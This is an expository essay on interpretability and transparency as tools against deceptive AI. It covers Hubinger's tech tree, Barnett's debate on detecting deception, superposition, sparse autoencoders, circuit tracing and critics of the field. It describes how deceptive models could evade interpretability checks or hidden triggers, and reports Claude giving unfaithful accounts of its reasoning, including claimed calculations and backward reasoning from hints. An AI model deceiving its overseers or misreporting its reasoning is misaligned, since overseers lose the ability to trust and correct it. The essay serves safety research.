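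Hubinger's 2019 proposal says what the tools should reveal. With the CoinRun agent, an overseer would want to know what the agent has learned about the level, which parts of the scene most affect its moves, what it would do if the coin were somewhere else, and what it is trying to reach. The agent's goal is easiest to identify if it has its own place in the network. Hubinger sketches a design with separate parts for beliefs, planning and goals, in which inspectors check that nothing has leaked from one part into another and training rewards the separation. The overseer could then concentrate on the goal and would only need to verify that the other parts favor no particular values. But the sketch assumes that the most capable models will be coherent planners that can be divided into these parts, which Hubinger calls a conjecture.

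### Preventing deception or detecting it

In late 2019 the researcher Matthew Barnett questioned whether transparency tools would be much use against a deceptive model. He imagined an overseer who is as intelligent as the model but can't read its weights, and so depends on a tool that turns the network into a short description, which leaves things out. Suppose that a network for recognizing cars has separate branches for daylight and darkness. It has learned that it will be deployed at night, and it uses its check for darkness as the signal to start misbehaving. The check looks like one of a great many routine adjustments for lighting, so the tool's description omits it. The overseer would have understood the danger if the description had included the check.

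Barnett thought it was a weak reply to say that a good tool would have included the check. If the tool is less intelligent than the model, the model can exploit whatever the tool misses, however clever the overseer is. If the tool is good enough to know which details matter, it could simply output "deceptive" or "not deceptive", and the overseer would have nothing left to do. Barnett suggested training a detector on the whole task instead, as developers of image generators do when they train a second network to spot fakes. If that second network saw only a report on odd shadows, the generator could fool it by getting only the shadows right.

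Shah asked what data such a detector would be trained on, and why it would generalize from that data to real models. Examples of deception are hard to get if the aim is never to produce a deceptive model. Barnett also acknowledged that a human overseer cannot be trained this way.

Hubinger accepted much of Barnett's argument. Once a model is fully deceptive and working out how to fool the tools, there isn't much hope of detecting and fixing the problem. Anyone who has to decide whether an arbitrary model is deceptive has, in Hubinger's view, already lost. But developers can avoid that position. The robot on the three-by-three grid goes to A in training only because it cares about later runs. A myopic model, Hubinger's term for one that cares only about its present task, has no such reason to pretend. If a model must stop being myopic before it can become deceptive, developers can watch for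 that change while the model isn't yet trying to conceal anything.

Barnett still thought an overseer could judge an arbitrary model, unless the model was much smarter than the overseer, but agreed that monitoring all of training would probably make any guarantee far stronger. Shah sided with Hubinger, provided that deception develops gradually. If a model could become a skilled deceiver between one inspection and the next, prevention would be no easier than detection. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence on how gradual the change would be.

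### What the tools must do in two proposals

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) asks whether each proposal's training objective is good, whether the model will pursue that objective, and whether the method could compete with less careful ones. Transparency tools are mainly relevant to the second question.

In one proposal that doesn't use amplification, developers train agents by reinforcement learning in a world where honesty, cooperation and obedience to instructions are an advantage, much as the human ancestral environment may have favored cooperation. They then inspect the trained agent with transparency tools. Olah compares this inspection to a mulligan, a free second shot in golf, because developers who find a problem can discard the model and start over. The tools would have to reveal the agent's actual goal. Hubinger thinks they could plausibly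 do this for an agent like the one in CoinRun, which had learned the wrong goal and didn't try to hide it. They seem unlikely to work on an agent that is trying to deceive the people inspecting it, so the checks probably have to happen during training.

Another proposal is to train a model to imitate a person who can consult the model, a form of amplification. Each time the target of imitation changes, the person and the earlier model inspect the new one. The inspectors are always at least as capable as the team that the new model learned from. They may still miss deception, because the new model can be more capable than its teachers and because deception may be easier to hide than to find. The tools must therefore catch deception, or the loss of myopia that comes before it, in the interval between two inspections.

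If developers inspect a model only occasionally, it has time to become deceptive between inspections. Relaxed adversarial training closes that gap by making the overseer's verdict part of the training score. Interpretability tools then have to supply a signal that pushes the model away from deception throughout training. Hubinger warns that the model may instead learn to satisfy the signal without meeting the condition it is meant to track, and end up with internals that are harder to read than before.

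### The warning about training on the readings

Researchers had seen this risk before Hubinger's proposal. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, suggested that people could give feedback on how a model reaches its decisions, so that it learns to make the right decisions for the right reasons. This could help with subtle biases that no single output reveals. But they warned that developers would then be optimizing the model to look good in the interface, and that the model might end up fooling them.

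Christiano's essay of the same year warned that incomprehensible failures might survive such training. He advised developers with unreliable tools to treat any potential catastrophe they discover as a near miss and seriously rework the project, instead of training the problem away and carrying on. Yudkowsky put the point bluntly in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022): "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

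All three warnings rest on the same argument. A detector's reading depends on both the model's reasoning and how visible that reasoning is to the detector, so training can lower the reading by changing either one. Suppose that 20 of the 100 models a developer might produce are deceptive, and that a detector catches 18 of them. Discarding those 18 cuts the deceptive share from 20% to about 2.4% (2 of 82). This is a real gain, but running the detector again won't catch the other two. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights a little at a time, doesn't need well-hidden models to choose from. It can gradually make the reasoning harder to detect if that lowers the reading more easily than removing the reasoning would.

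When a reader raised this objection to relaxed adversarial training, Hubinger answered that the check only has to work until the point where a model would become deceptive. Until then, the only pressure against the check comes from gradient descent, which doesn't deliberately deceive. Hubinger thought this kind of overfitting could be prevented, especially if the check enforced something as simple as myopia. Xu likewise expected weaker pressure from the training procedure than from a deceptive model. This answer makes the problem smaller but doesn't remove it, because the argument that the warnings share requires only a mindless search that is rewarded for low readings.

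Yudkowsky also objected that, even if the readings are accurate, learning that a moderately capable system is planning to kill people doesn't tell anyone how to build a more capable system that has no such plan.

### The tech tree

By 2022 Hubinger had come to see transparency as the condition for a good outcome that was hardest to replace and that researchers were least likely to meet by default. Without it, developers would have to get the internal structure of their models right on the first try. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (Hubinger, 2022) describes eight levels of ability that researchers might reach as they work toward it.

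The levels differ in how much of the model they cover. Best-case transparency lets researchers choose a part of the model, such as an attention head, and explain what it does. (Attention heads move information between words in a language model.) Worst-case transparency requires researchers to answer questions about the whole model, such as whether any part of it contains a plan to deceive. The levels also differ in whether researchers can explain only the finished model or also how training produced it, and in whether the tools still work on a model that is trying to evade them.

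The remaining distinction is whether a tool is robust to training. Suppose the tools indicate that a model cares about gold coins, and developers penalize that reading during training. If the tools are robust to training, the model will stop caring about gold coins; otherwise, it may keep caring about them while the tools indicate that it doesn't.

| Level | Coverage | What researchers can do | Works on deceptive models |
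|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chosen parts | Explain the finished model | Not required |
| 2 | Chosen parts | Explain how training produced it | Not required |
| 3 | Chosen parts | Train on the readings | Not required |
| 4 | Whole model | Explain the finished model | Not required |
| 5 | Whole model | Explain how training produced it | Not required |
| 6 | Whole model | Train on the readings | Not required |
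| 7 | Whole model | Explain how training produced it | Yes |
| 8 | Whole model | Train on the readings | Yes |

Work on circuits belongs to level 1. Hubinger considers this level necessary for all the others and the most tractable, with scale as the only real obstacle. But he doesn't expect it to do much for alignment directly. Deception could be hidden in the parts nobody has explained, or in the way well-understood parts interact.

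Level 2 had one prominent success by 2022. Olsson and colleagues found that language models develop "induction heads", which continue a repeated pattern (after A B … A, they predict B), and that these appear abruptly during training. The finding shows that researchers can watch an ability emerge. It is also a reason to be careful with Shah's condition, since at least one ability doesn't emerge gradually.

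There had been essentially no progress on level 3. Hubinger expected it to depend on level 2, because a researcher who knows why gradient descent changed a weight can tell whether the change made the model clearer or exploited a flaw in the transparency tool. A first experiment could use a measure of whether attention heads copy text to train a small model to have only copying heads, then check whether the model actually relies on copying or satisfies the measure while doing something else.

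Levels 4 and 5 cover the whole model but may fail if it is deceptive, and a developer who has reached only these levels can't tell whether it is. Level 6 has the same limitation, but it is the first level at which Hubinger thinks a solution to alignment is within reach. Developers at that level could train away something that deception requires, such as planning far ahead, before any deceptive model exists. This fails if a model can become deceptive in another way. For instance, a model with a short planning horizon might cooperate with later versions of itself and so behave like one with a long horizon.

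Hubinger thinks level 7 is harder than level 6. Level 6 has to withstand gradient descent, which moves in small local steps that researchers might learn to follow, although it has direct access to every weight and far more computing power than the model uses when it runs. A deceptive model, however, can plan to behave well until something very strange happens and only then reconsider, without knowing how its own thoughts appear in its activations. Hubinger compares this to people learning to beat a lie detector by reasoning about how it works. The table has no separate level for inspecting a finished deceptive model because Hubinger suspects that the only way to understand such a model is to have watched it form.

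### Hubinger's position in late 2025

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025), adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, judges most current language models to be fairly well aligned. The misaligned behavior researchers had seen so far was easy to detect, partly because the models wrote their reasons in the chain of thought. Hubinger worries most about reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, which rewards gathering resources and influence. Enough of this training might produce an agent with long-term goals that behaves well in training to protect those goals. At the beginning of 2024, Hubinger put the chance of a catastrophic problem of this kind at 20 to 25%. In late 2025, Hubinger still considered it the most concerning possibility and thought developers had barely begun to encounter it.

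Hubinger expects behavioral tests to become less informative as models improve, but sees no comparable reason why inspecting a model's internals should get harder. A more capable model can act aligned more convincingly in a test, but it isn't clear that it would be better at not thinking about the act. This is more hopeful than the 2022 account, in which a deceptive model had simple ways to keep its thoughts from revealing its deception, such as rarely thinking about it.

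The practical proposal is also more modest. Hubinger wants to use interpretability to monitor for misalignment during training, and to build deliberately misaligned models whose flaw only interpretability can detect, so that researchers can practice fixing it. Developers would use the readings as feedback. Unlike relaxed adversarial training, the proposal doesn't call for adding them to the model's training score. Interpretability comes first on a list of nine lines of work, which also includes designing training so that developers can trust the result even when they can't reliably check the model's alignment.

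## The view that full reverse-engineering is the way to verify a model

The upper levels of Hubinger's tech tree require answers about a whole network, such as whether any part of it contains a plan to deceive. Chris Olah had already proposed getting such answers by reverse-engineering the network until every part of it was explained. Hubinger described the proposal in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), when Olah led a research team at OpenAI. Hubinger based the account on long exchanges with Olah but warned that it was an interpretation of Olah's views.

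### What Olah hoped to gain

Olah saw four uses for understanding networks and ranked pre-deployment auditing first. His team measured its progress with an auditing game. One researcher alters a network, for instance by making it label any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another has to find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the pictures the network gets wrong. That restriction makes the game relevant to safety, because an overseer who fears a disaster can't wait for mistakes to happen and then study them. Researchers have since played versions of the game with language models that have hidden goals.

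The second use was deliberate design. Developers mostly improved their models by trying many techniques and keeping whatever scored best. Olah compared this to building bridges by piling up wood. People who have only seen bridges built this way may not know what to worry about in a bigger one, but once they have seen a proper structural analysis, they would be alarmed if the next project lacked one. Olah expected even a partial understanding of networks to change what developers found acceptable.

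The third use was feedback on how a model makes decisions, which Olah and colleagues had suggested, with a warning, in 2018. Olah compared it to asking students to show their work. A related tool, model diffing, would compare two versions of a network and list the changes in terms people understand. Hubinger thought an overseer could use model diffing to track a model during relaxed adversarial training.

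The last and most radical use was to train a network only to predict data, never let it act, and look inside to learn what it had discovered about the world. Olah called this a microscope. Google Translate gives users translations, whereas a microscope would give them the knowledge of language that the system had to learn to translate. Olah agreed that systems that act would probably outcompete microscopes, and he mostly bet on the other three uses.

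All four require someone to be able to read the network, which many people in AI safety doubted was possible. Olah compared reverse-engineering a network to running a compiler backward. A compiler turns code people can read into machine instructions, and reverse-engineering would turn a network into readable code. That code might be as long as the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines, but it would be faithful to the network. Most other interpretability work aimed only to approximate what a network did in particular cases, and an overseer can't learn from such approximations what it would do in others.

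Olah also had a theory of how interpretability changes with scale. Very simple models, such as linear regressions, are easy to read. Somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use muddled ones instead. Still stronger models have clearer concepts, and Olah had found InceptionV1, an image classifier, easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. Olah expected this trend to last until models reached roughly human ability. Beyond that, their concepts would still be clear but increasingly alien. Hubinger added that an amplified overseer might be able to understand these concepts beyond the point where a person could.

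### Features and circuits

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, turned this hope into three claims.

1. Features are the basic units of a neural network. Each is a direction in the activations of a layer, meaning a particular combination of neurons (often just one), and people can understand it.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks.

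The researchers called the claims speculative and compared them to three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims are still accepted in modern biology, and the third was badly wrong.

Their simplest circuit detects curves. One early layer of InceptionV1 contains a family of neurons that respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover all orientations. The neurons get much of their input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. A five-by-five grid of weights, one for each relative position in the image, connects an early detector to a later one. When both detect the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid lie along an arc, surrounded by zeros or small negative weights. The later neuron is therefore activated by short pieces of curve that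 lie end to end along a longer one. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights, so they reduce the later neuron's activation.

To check this account, Olah and colleagues drew artificial curves and found that each neuron fired only near its own orientation. They also rotated photographs and saw one neuron stop firing as the next began. Finally, they set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, using only their understanding of the algorithm, and the result closely mimicked the original. A wrong account of the mechanism would be unlikely to pass this last test.

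None of this ruled out a rare second kind of image that would also make the neurons fire. Such an image matters little in a study of vision, but an overseer checking whether a model misbehaves under one unusual condition needs to know about such cases.

Olah (2023) argued in *Interpretability Dreams* for starting with individual weights, even though the overseer wants to know about honesty or aims, because researchers who begin with a plausible idea easily find false support for it. For example, they might train a probe, a simple classifier, to read "dog's head" from a layer's activations. The probe may succeed on a layer that has detectors only for fur, snouts and eyes, because together these predict a dog's head very well. The researchers would then wrongly conclude that the layer represents dogs' heads, a concept the network forms only later. A claim about a small circuit is easier to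 refute, since anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. Olah hoped researchers could break down larger claims about a model's behavior into claims of this kind.

How much work an overseer would face depends on whether the third claim is true. If circuits recur across models, researchers can apply what they learn about one model to its successors, but otherwise they must start again with each release. In 2020 the evidence for recurrence was anecdotal. Researchers had found curve detectors in four families of image classifier.

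### More features than neurons

Full reverse-engineering depends on finding the right units, and individual neurons often aren't. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When a neuron with five unrelated meanings feeds into another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings.

Another part of the network suggests how such neurons arise. One layer has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no neuron just for cars and instead spreads the information about them over neurons that mostly detect dogs, which researchers call superposition. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, so later layers can usually distinguish them, and the network needs one fewer neuron.

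In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reproduced superposition in networks small enough to analyze completely. One network had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. When many features were present at once, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was present only 5% of the time and all were equally important, it stored all five as arrows in a plane, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

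In a simple case, each feature is either absent (0) or present (1), and the five arrows are about 1.2 units long and 72 degrees apart. The network's state is the sum of the arrows for the features that are present. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of the state and that feature's arrow (which is large when the two point the same way), subtracts 0.45 and replaces any negative result with zero. An arrow's dot product is 1.45 with itself, 0.45 with each neighbor and −1.17 with each of the two far arrows.

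| Features present | Readings for features 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0 |

The network reproduces a single feature perfectly and two neighboring features too strongly. But when features 1 and 3 are both present, it misses both and registers feature 2, which is absent. If each of the five features is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are present together only about 2.3% of the time. The network represents all five features with occasional errors instead of losing three of them altogether.

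Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this, especially the geometry, applies to real networks. But the pressure toward superposition should be strong in language models, which have to represent huge numbers of people, places and phrases that rarely come up.

### Sparse autoencoders

Developers could try to build models without superposition, though Elhage and colleagues expected such models to perform much worse. The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and work out afterward which directions it uses. The main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of features.

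Let x be the list of activations in one layer while the model processes one word. The encoder computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

E is a table of learned weights, b is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations:

x̂ = Df + c

Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and c is another learned offset. Training minimizes the loss

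‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).

The first term is the error in rebuilding x. The second charges for every active feature in proportion to its strength, and λ sets the price. (The directions have a fixed length, since training could otherwise avoid the charge by making strengths smaller and directions longer.)

The pentagon shows why the penalty is necessary. When only feature 1 is present, the state is the first arrow. An autoencoder could represent this state as feature 1 at strength 1, with a penalty of λ. It could also use features 2 and 5 at strength 1.62 each, because those two scaled arrows add up to the first, but the penalty would then be 3.24λ. Both descriptions have zero error, so only the penalty favors the one that matches what the network stored.

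By 2024 Anthropic had used sparse autoencoders to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, then a medium-sized commercial model. One feature represented hedging or hesitating, literally or figuratively, and another represented genres of music that express discontent. When researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations, which is good evidence that the feature influenced its output. In 2024 sparse autoencoders looked like the missing step between neurons and circuits, but they later proved disappointing on some practical tasks.

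### Tracing a computation

A researcher can use a dictionary to see which concepts are active, but not how the model got from one to the next. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to follow those steps.

A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between words, and layers called MLPs, in which neurons process the information at each word. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations and leaves unexplained the neurons that produced them. Ameisen and colleagues instead trained a transcoder, which takes in what an MLP takes in and has to predict what the MLP puts out. Its features can therefore stand in for the neurons. In their version, a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one. At layer 3, for example,

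a₃ = JumpReLU(E₃x₃)

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃.

Here x₃ is the information reaching layer 3, and a₃ lists the strengths of that layer's features. JumpReLU sets strengths below a threshold to zero. The prediction ŷ₃ sums contributions from the features of layers 1, 2 and 3, and D₁₃ holds the directions that layer 1's features write into layer 3. The loss again combines an error term with a penalty for active features.

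Replacing every MLP with the transcoder produces a rough copy of the model, called a replacement model. In a test on an 18-layer model, the copy's most likely next word matched the original's on half of a varied set of prompts, from which the researchers had excluded those where the original was very confident. To study a particular prompt, they add back the difference between the copy and the original as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also hold fixed the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but it may use a different mechanism.

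With those parts held fixed, one feature's contribution to another is its strength multiplied by the weight from the first to the second. For example, if a "Texas" feature has strength 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", it contributes 2. If other features contribute 3 and −1, the "Austin" feature receives 4 in total and becomes active if that exceeds its threshold. An attribution graph records all these contributions, from the words of the prompt to the model's output.

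The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections. An algorithm keeps the most influential ones, which typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and leaves a graph that explains a fifth less of the behavior. The smaller graph often still has hundreds of nodes, and researchers then group those with related meanings by hand.

The graph describes a copy of the model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. Researchers test it by changing features in the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" led to "Texas", which combined with "capital" to lead to "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

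### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Addition is a better test of whether reverse-engineering can teach an overseer something new, because most people already think they know how it works. To add 36 and 59, a model might have memorized the answer, or it might use the method children learn at school. They start with the right-hand column, where 6 + 9 makes 15, so they write 5 and carry 1. Then they add 3 + 5 + 1 to get 9, which makes the answer 95.

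Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59 and traced how it arrived at 95. To find out what each feature responded to, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where the feature was active. Their graph of the model's computation had two main parallel paths.

The first path works with approximate sizes. One feature for adding something near 57 feeds another for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds a third for a sum near 92.

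The second path deals only with last digits. A feature for a number ending in 9 feeds one for adding something that ends in 9. This in turn feeds a feature that acts like an entry in a memorized table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5.

The model then combines the results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92. The rough path can be off by several units without changing the answer, because the next numbers ending in 5 are ten away. The model also doesn't need to carry a 1, since the rough path already determines the tens.

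The researchers then asked Claude the same sum in a conversation and had it briefly explain how it got the answer. Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. But when the researchers traced the answer it gave in that conversation, they found the same kinds of features as before, so it hadn't switched to the school method.

Anthropic's plain-language account of the work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), suggests why Claude's explanation of its arithmetic differs from the method it uses. Claude probably learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but it had to learn to do arithmetic directly, without such hints. The explanation need not have been an attempt to deceive anyone.

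An overseer could not have detected the mismatch from the explanation, because the answer is correct, the method is valid and the steps are consistent. Asking Claude again would only have produced another explanation from the same source. An overseer who relied on the explanation would also make wrong predictions. They would expect Claude to answer 85 if the carrying step failed, but Claude's method has no carrying step.

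The last-digit feature also turned up in text that did not look like addition. One example was a citation of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36. The journal dates from about 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 with the one for numbers ending in 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit. Understanding a mechanism found in simple sums had made it possible to predict the effect of a change in a different setting. Reverse-engineering has to support such predictions far more widely if it is to tell us anything about untested situations.

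Other cases are closer to what worries an overseer. When Claude computed the square root of 0.64, the steps it wrote matched features active inside it, including one for the square root of 64. When asked for the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily compute, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backward from the hint to find steps that led there. The backward reasoning is the stronger finding because the researchers observed it, while the missing calculation might only reflect an incomplete graph.

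The graphs are very incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then saw only a small part of the mechanism. Each graph covers a single prompt, and it doesn't explain why the model moved information from one word to another, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. In 2025 a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words. The addition result gives an overseer a reason not to simply trust a model's account of its own reasoning and, in favorable cases, a way to check that account, but it doesn't extend to the model's aims.

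### From known parts to a safe whole

The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) presents reverse-engineering as a guide to building transparent, value-aligned systems. Sharkey and colleagues give the program broader aims. They want to monitor models for signs of dangerous thinking, change their internal mechanisms, predict their behavior in new situations, improve how they train and run, and extract what they have learned about the world. They consider a network understood when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Of these two criteria, only prediction comes close to what a wary overseer needs.

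Olah's 2023 essay describes the most ambitious version of this view. People concerned with safety want to be able to claim that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate them, whatever the input. Machine learning normally supports only claims about average behavior on inputs like those already seen. Testing can't cover every input, because there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-word prompts from a vocabulary of 50,000 words.

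A network, however, has a finite number of parts. Elhage and colleagues argued that if researchers could list every feature, they could replace a claim about all inputs with one about all features. This would help with the model triggered by the factors of RSA-2048. Nobody can produce that input, but the weights must contain the machinery for multiplying two numbers and comparing the result with RSA-2048, so a complete account of the network would include that machinery even without the factors.

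Finding a "deception" feature would not show whether a model is deceptive, because any model that can understand a story about deception presumably has one. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggested a subtler claim, that the features for deceptive behavior play no part in certain circuits, such as those that determine the model's answers to its user.

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Everything the network computes, it computes with features.
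2. Researchers can find all of them.
3. Researchers can tell what each feature does and how it acts on the others.
4. Deliberately harmful behavior would require a recognizable arrangement of features.
5. This network contains no such arrangement.
6. So this network will not deliberately do harm on any input.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Researchers would check the fifth premise for each model, and the other four are claims about networks and about what people can find out.

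*Zoom In* supports a weaker claim than premise 1, namely that networks represent many things as directions. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, accepts this but doubts that they represent everything that way. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the essay points out that a system can know something tacitly. For example, a chess program may have no feature for the rule that knights move in an L, only many habits that together keep its knights to legal moves. If a tendency to deceive were tacit in this sense, a complete list of features could have no entry for it. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* raises the related problem that the features a model thinks with don't have to form a dictionary for its activations, but a sparse autoencoder looks for such a dictionary.

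Premise 2 requires a way to tell when the list of features is complete. Suppose a model represents red, blue and green separately from circles, triangles and squares. That makes six features, but a larger dictionary might list the nine combinations instead, so a longer list isn't always more complete. A dictionary learned from ordinary text may also lack a feature that such text never activates.

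Researchers usually learn what a feature means by looking at the texts that activate it most. But a program may also count how many times it has repeated a step, and that count corresponds to nothing in its input or output. The essay predicts that some features will be like this, and that others will play different roles in different circuits. If so, Premise 3 requires researchers to understand the whole program before they can be sure about its parts.

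The amount of work is also daunting. At one minute per feature, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than 8,000 years to read a billion features. Olah hopes that features fall into families, such as one feature for each combination of a word and a language, so that people could understand them like a well-organized database. The other option is to have AI systems read the features. Olah accepts that this may be necessary but doesn't like relying on one model to check the safety of another, because both could fail in the same way.

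On premise 4, Hubinger had warned that deception might lie in interactions between well-understood parts. A billion features form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, and a harmful arrangement could involve many more than two features. Olah also admits that nobody knows how to define a "deliberate" failure precisely.

These objections are stronger against the word "never" than against the methods. The DeepMind essay was written by someone who works on sparse autoencoders and thinks they can be useful even if the strong hypothesis is false. Olah called the plan highly speculative and said it had a significant chance of not working.

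The best argument for full reverse-engineering is that it would cover what other methods miss. Behavioral tests cover only the inputs somebody tries, and a probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. A complete and faithful account of a network would include triggers that no tester could produce and dangers that nobody had imagined. The curve detectors and the addition circuit show that parts of real networks can be read this way. The claim that a whole network can be read this way is much larger, and a few successes chosen because they worked are weak evidence for it.

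### The aim for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed to reach the point where interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The long-term goal was an "MRI for AI", a scan likely to reveal a wide range of problems in a new model, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users get around its safeguards.

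Amodei's target is less demanding than the standard in Olah's argument. To detect most problems, researchers need a scan that usually finds a fault when there is one. They don't need to list every feature or prove that anything is absent. Anthropic had begun to practice with auditing games, in which teams looked for a planted flaw, and some of the teams that found it had made good use of interpretability tools. But a scan that detects most problems doesn't guarantee much about a model that hides its aims, since the problems it misses may be the hardest to see.

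Amodei acknowledged that the 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet might be a small fraction of the total, because even a small model could contain a billion concepts or more. Researchers had traced only a few circuits by hand, and he expected there to be millions. Even if they knew all of them, they would still have to work out how to use that knowledge to reduce risk.

In the same essay, Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, a slower schedule than the company's own goal. He also thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. To gain time, he called for more researchers to join the field and for export controls on chips to China. He argued that a lead of even one or two years might decide whether this kind of diagnosis essentially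 worked by the time such systems arrived.

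## The view that the research program displaced the goal

By the time Amodei set that target, critics had been arguing for two years that mechanistic interpretability wasn't giving overseers what they needed. Their arguments suggest a more serious charge, that the research program replaced the requirement it was meant to serve, though none of the main critics puts it in quite those words. The charge is easier to assess as three claims, since any of them could be true without the others.

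| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The name changed from transparency to interpretability | Researchers dropped the older word, and the overseer along with it | Researchers kept using both words for the same demand |
| The measure of success changed from what an overseer can verify to how well researchers can decompose activations | Teams chose methods by decomposition scores, and better scores didn't help with tasks an overseer cares about | Better scores did help with such tasks, or teams had tested on them all along |
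| People and attention followed the new measure | Researchers joined because of the measure, and gave up or passed over work on verification | They arrived before the measure did, or wouldn't have worked on verification anyway |

### The change of name

Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted algorithms that were transparent to inspection, and Christiano and Hubinger wanted transparency during training. The researchers who took up circuits in 2020 called their work interpretability. The difference matters because a system is transparent to somebody, who either can or can't see what they need to see, whereas a researcher can interpret a network for no one in particular. Räz, a philosopher, cites computer scientists and other philosophers who complain that "interpretability" has no single clear meaning, and Nanda and colleagues write that the field has no agreed definition of mechanistic interpretability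 either.

But the word "transparency" remained in use. Olah and colleagues were already writing about interpretability in 2018, the year of Christiano's essay on transparency. Hubinger put both words in the title of the 2022 tech tree, and Carlsmith was still writing about "transparency tools" in 2025. The first claim is therefore true only as a shift of emphasis, which would matter little if the measure of success had stayed the same.

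### The critics' case

Neel Nanda, who now runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, listed 20 ways in which interpretability might reduce risk. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie rejected most of them in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). Segerie's general objection is that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it.

Nanda's list included the idea that interpretability could help predict future systems, as when the study of induction heads showed that models can gain an ability abruptly. Segerie replies that ordinary measurements had already shown this. Researchers tracked the model's errors during training and asked it to copy random strings, which it suddenly became able to do. Looking inside the model added only that the induction heads appeared at the same time. Segerie also predicted that if a company ever announced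 it had caught a language model deceiving people, it would most likely have found the deception by prompting the model.

Segerie thinks listing every feature and checking for dangerous ones, as Olah hopes to do, would fail even if the list were complete. A feature for guns or deception doesn't make a model dangerous. And some worrying properties, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, are built from ordinary features like the date, the place and what the user wants. Developers can't remove those features without making the model worse at its job.

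Segerie suggests that developers could instead keep models reasoning in plain English, or build a large system out of smaller models that send each other readable messages. Segerie calls this steering the world toward transparency. On this view, interpretability is one route to transparency, and it draws effort away from better ones. But the proposal depends on the readable text being the model's real reasoning, and Claude's false account of how it adds 36 and 59 is a reason to doubt that it is.

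Stephen Casper's criticism is more sympathetic to the research. *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (Casper, 2023), a series of 12 posts that began in February 2023, complained of a gap between interpretability research and its use by engineers. Casper proposed judging a tool by what someone can do with it. A good tool should let its user predict how a model will handle new inputs, edit the model so that it behaves as intended, or replace it with a simpler system recovered from its internals. An appealing story about a circuit that was chosen because it looked easy to explain does not meet any of these criteria.

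Casper then set a challenge with two small networks, an image classifier and a one-layer transformer. Contestants had to work out the rule behind each network's labels, and because Casper had picked the networks, they couldn't choose an easy case. In an interview with Filan (2023), Casper also described a benchmark that tests whether interpretability tools can find Trojan horses, hidden triggers that somebody has planted in a network. Casper considers finding them very similar to finding deceptive alignment, since in both cases the trigger is hard to come across during development. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues similarly argue that the field lacks criteria for evaluating its results more than it lacks new methods.

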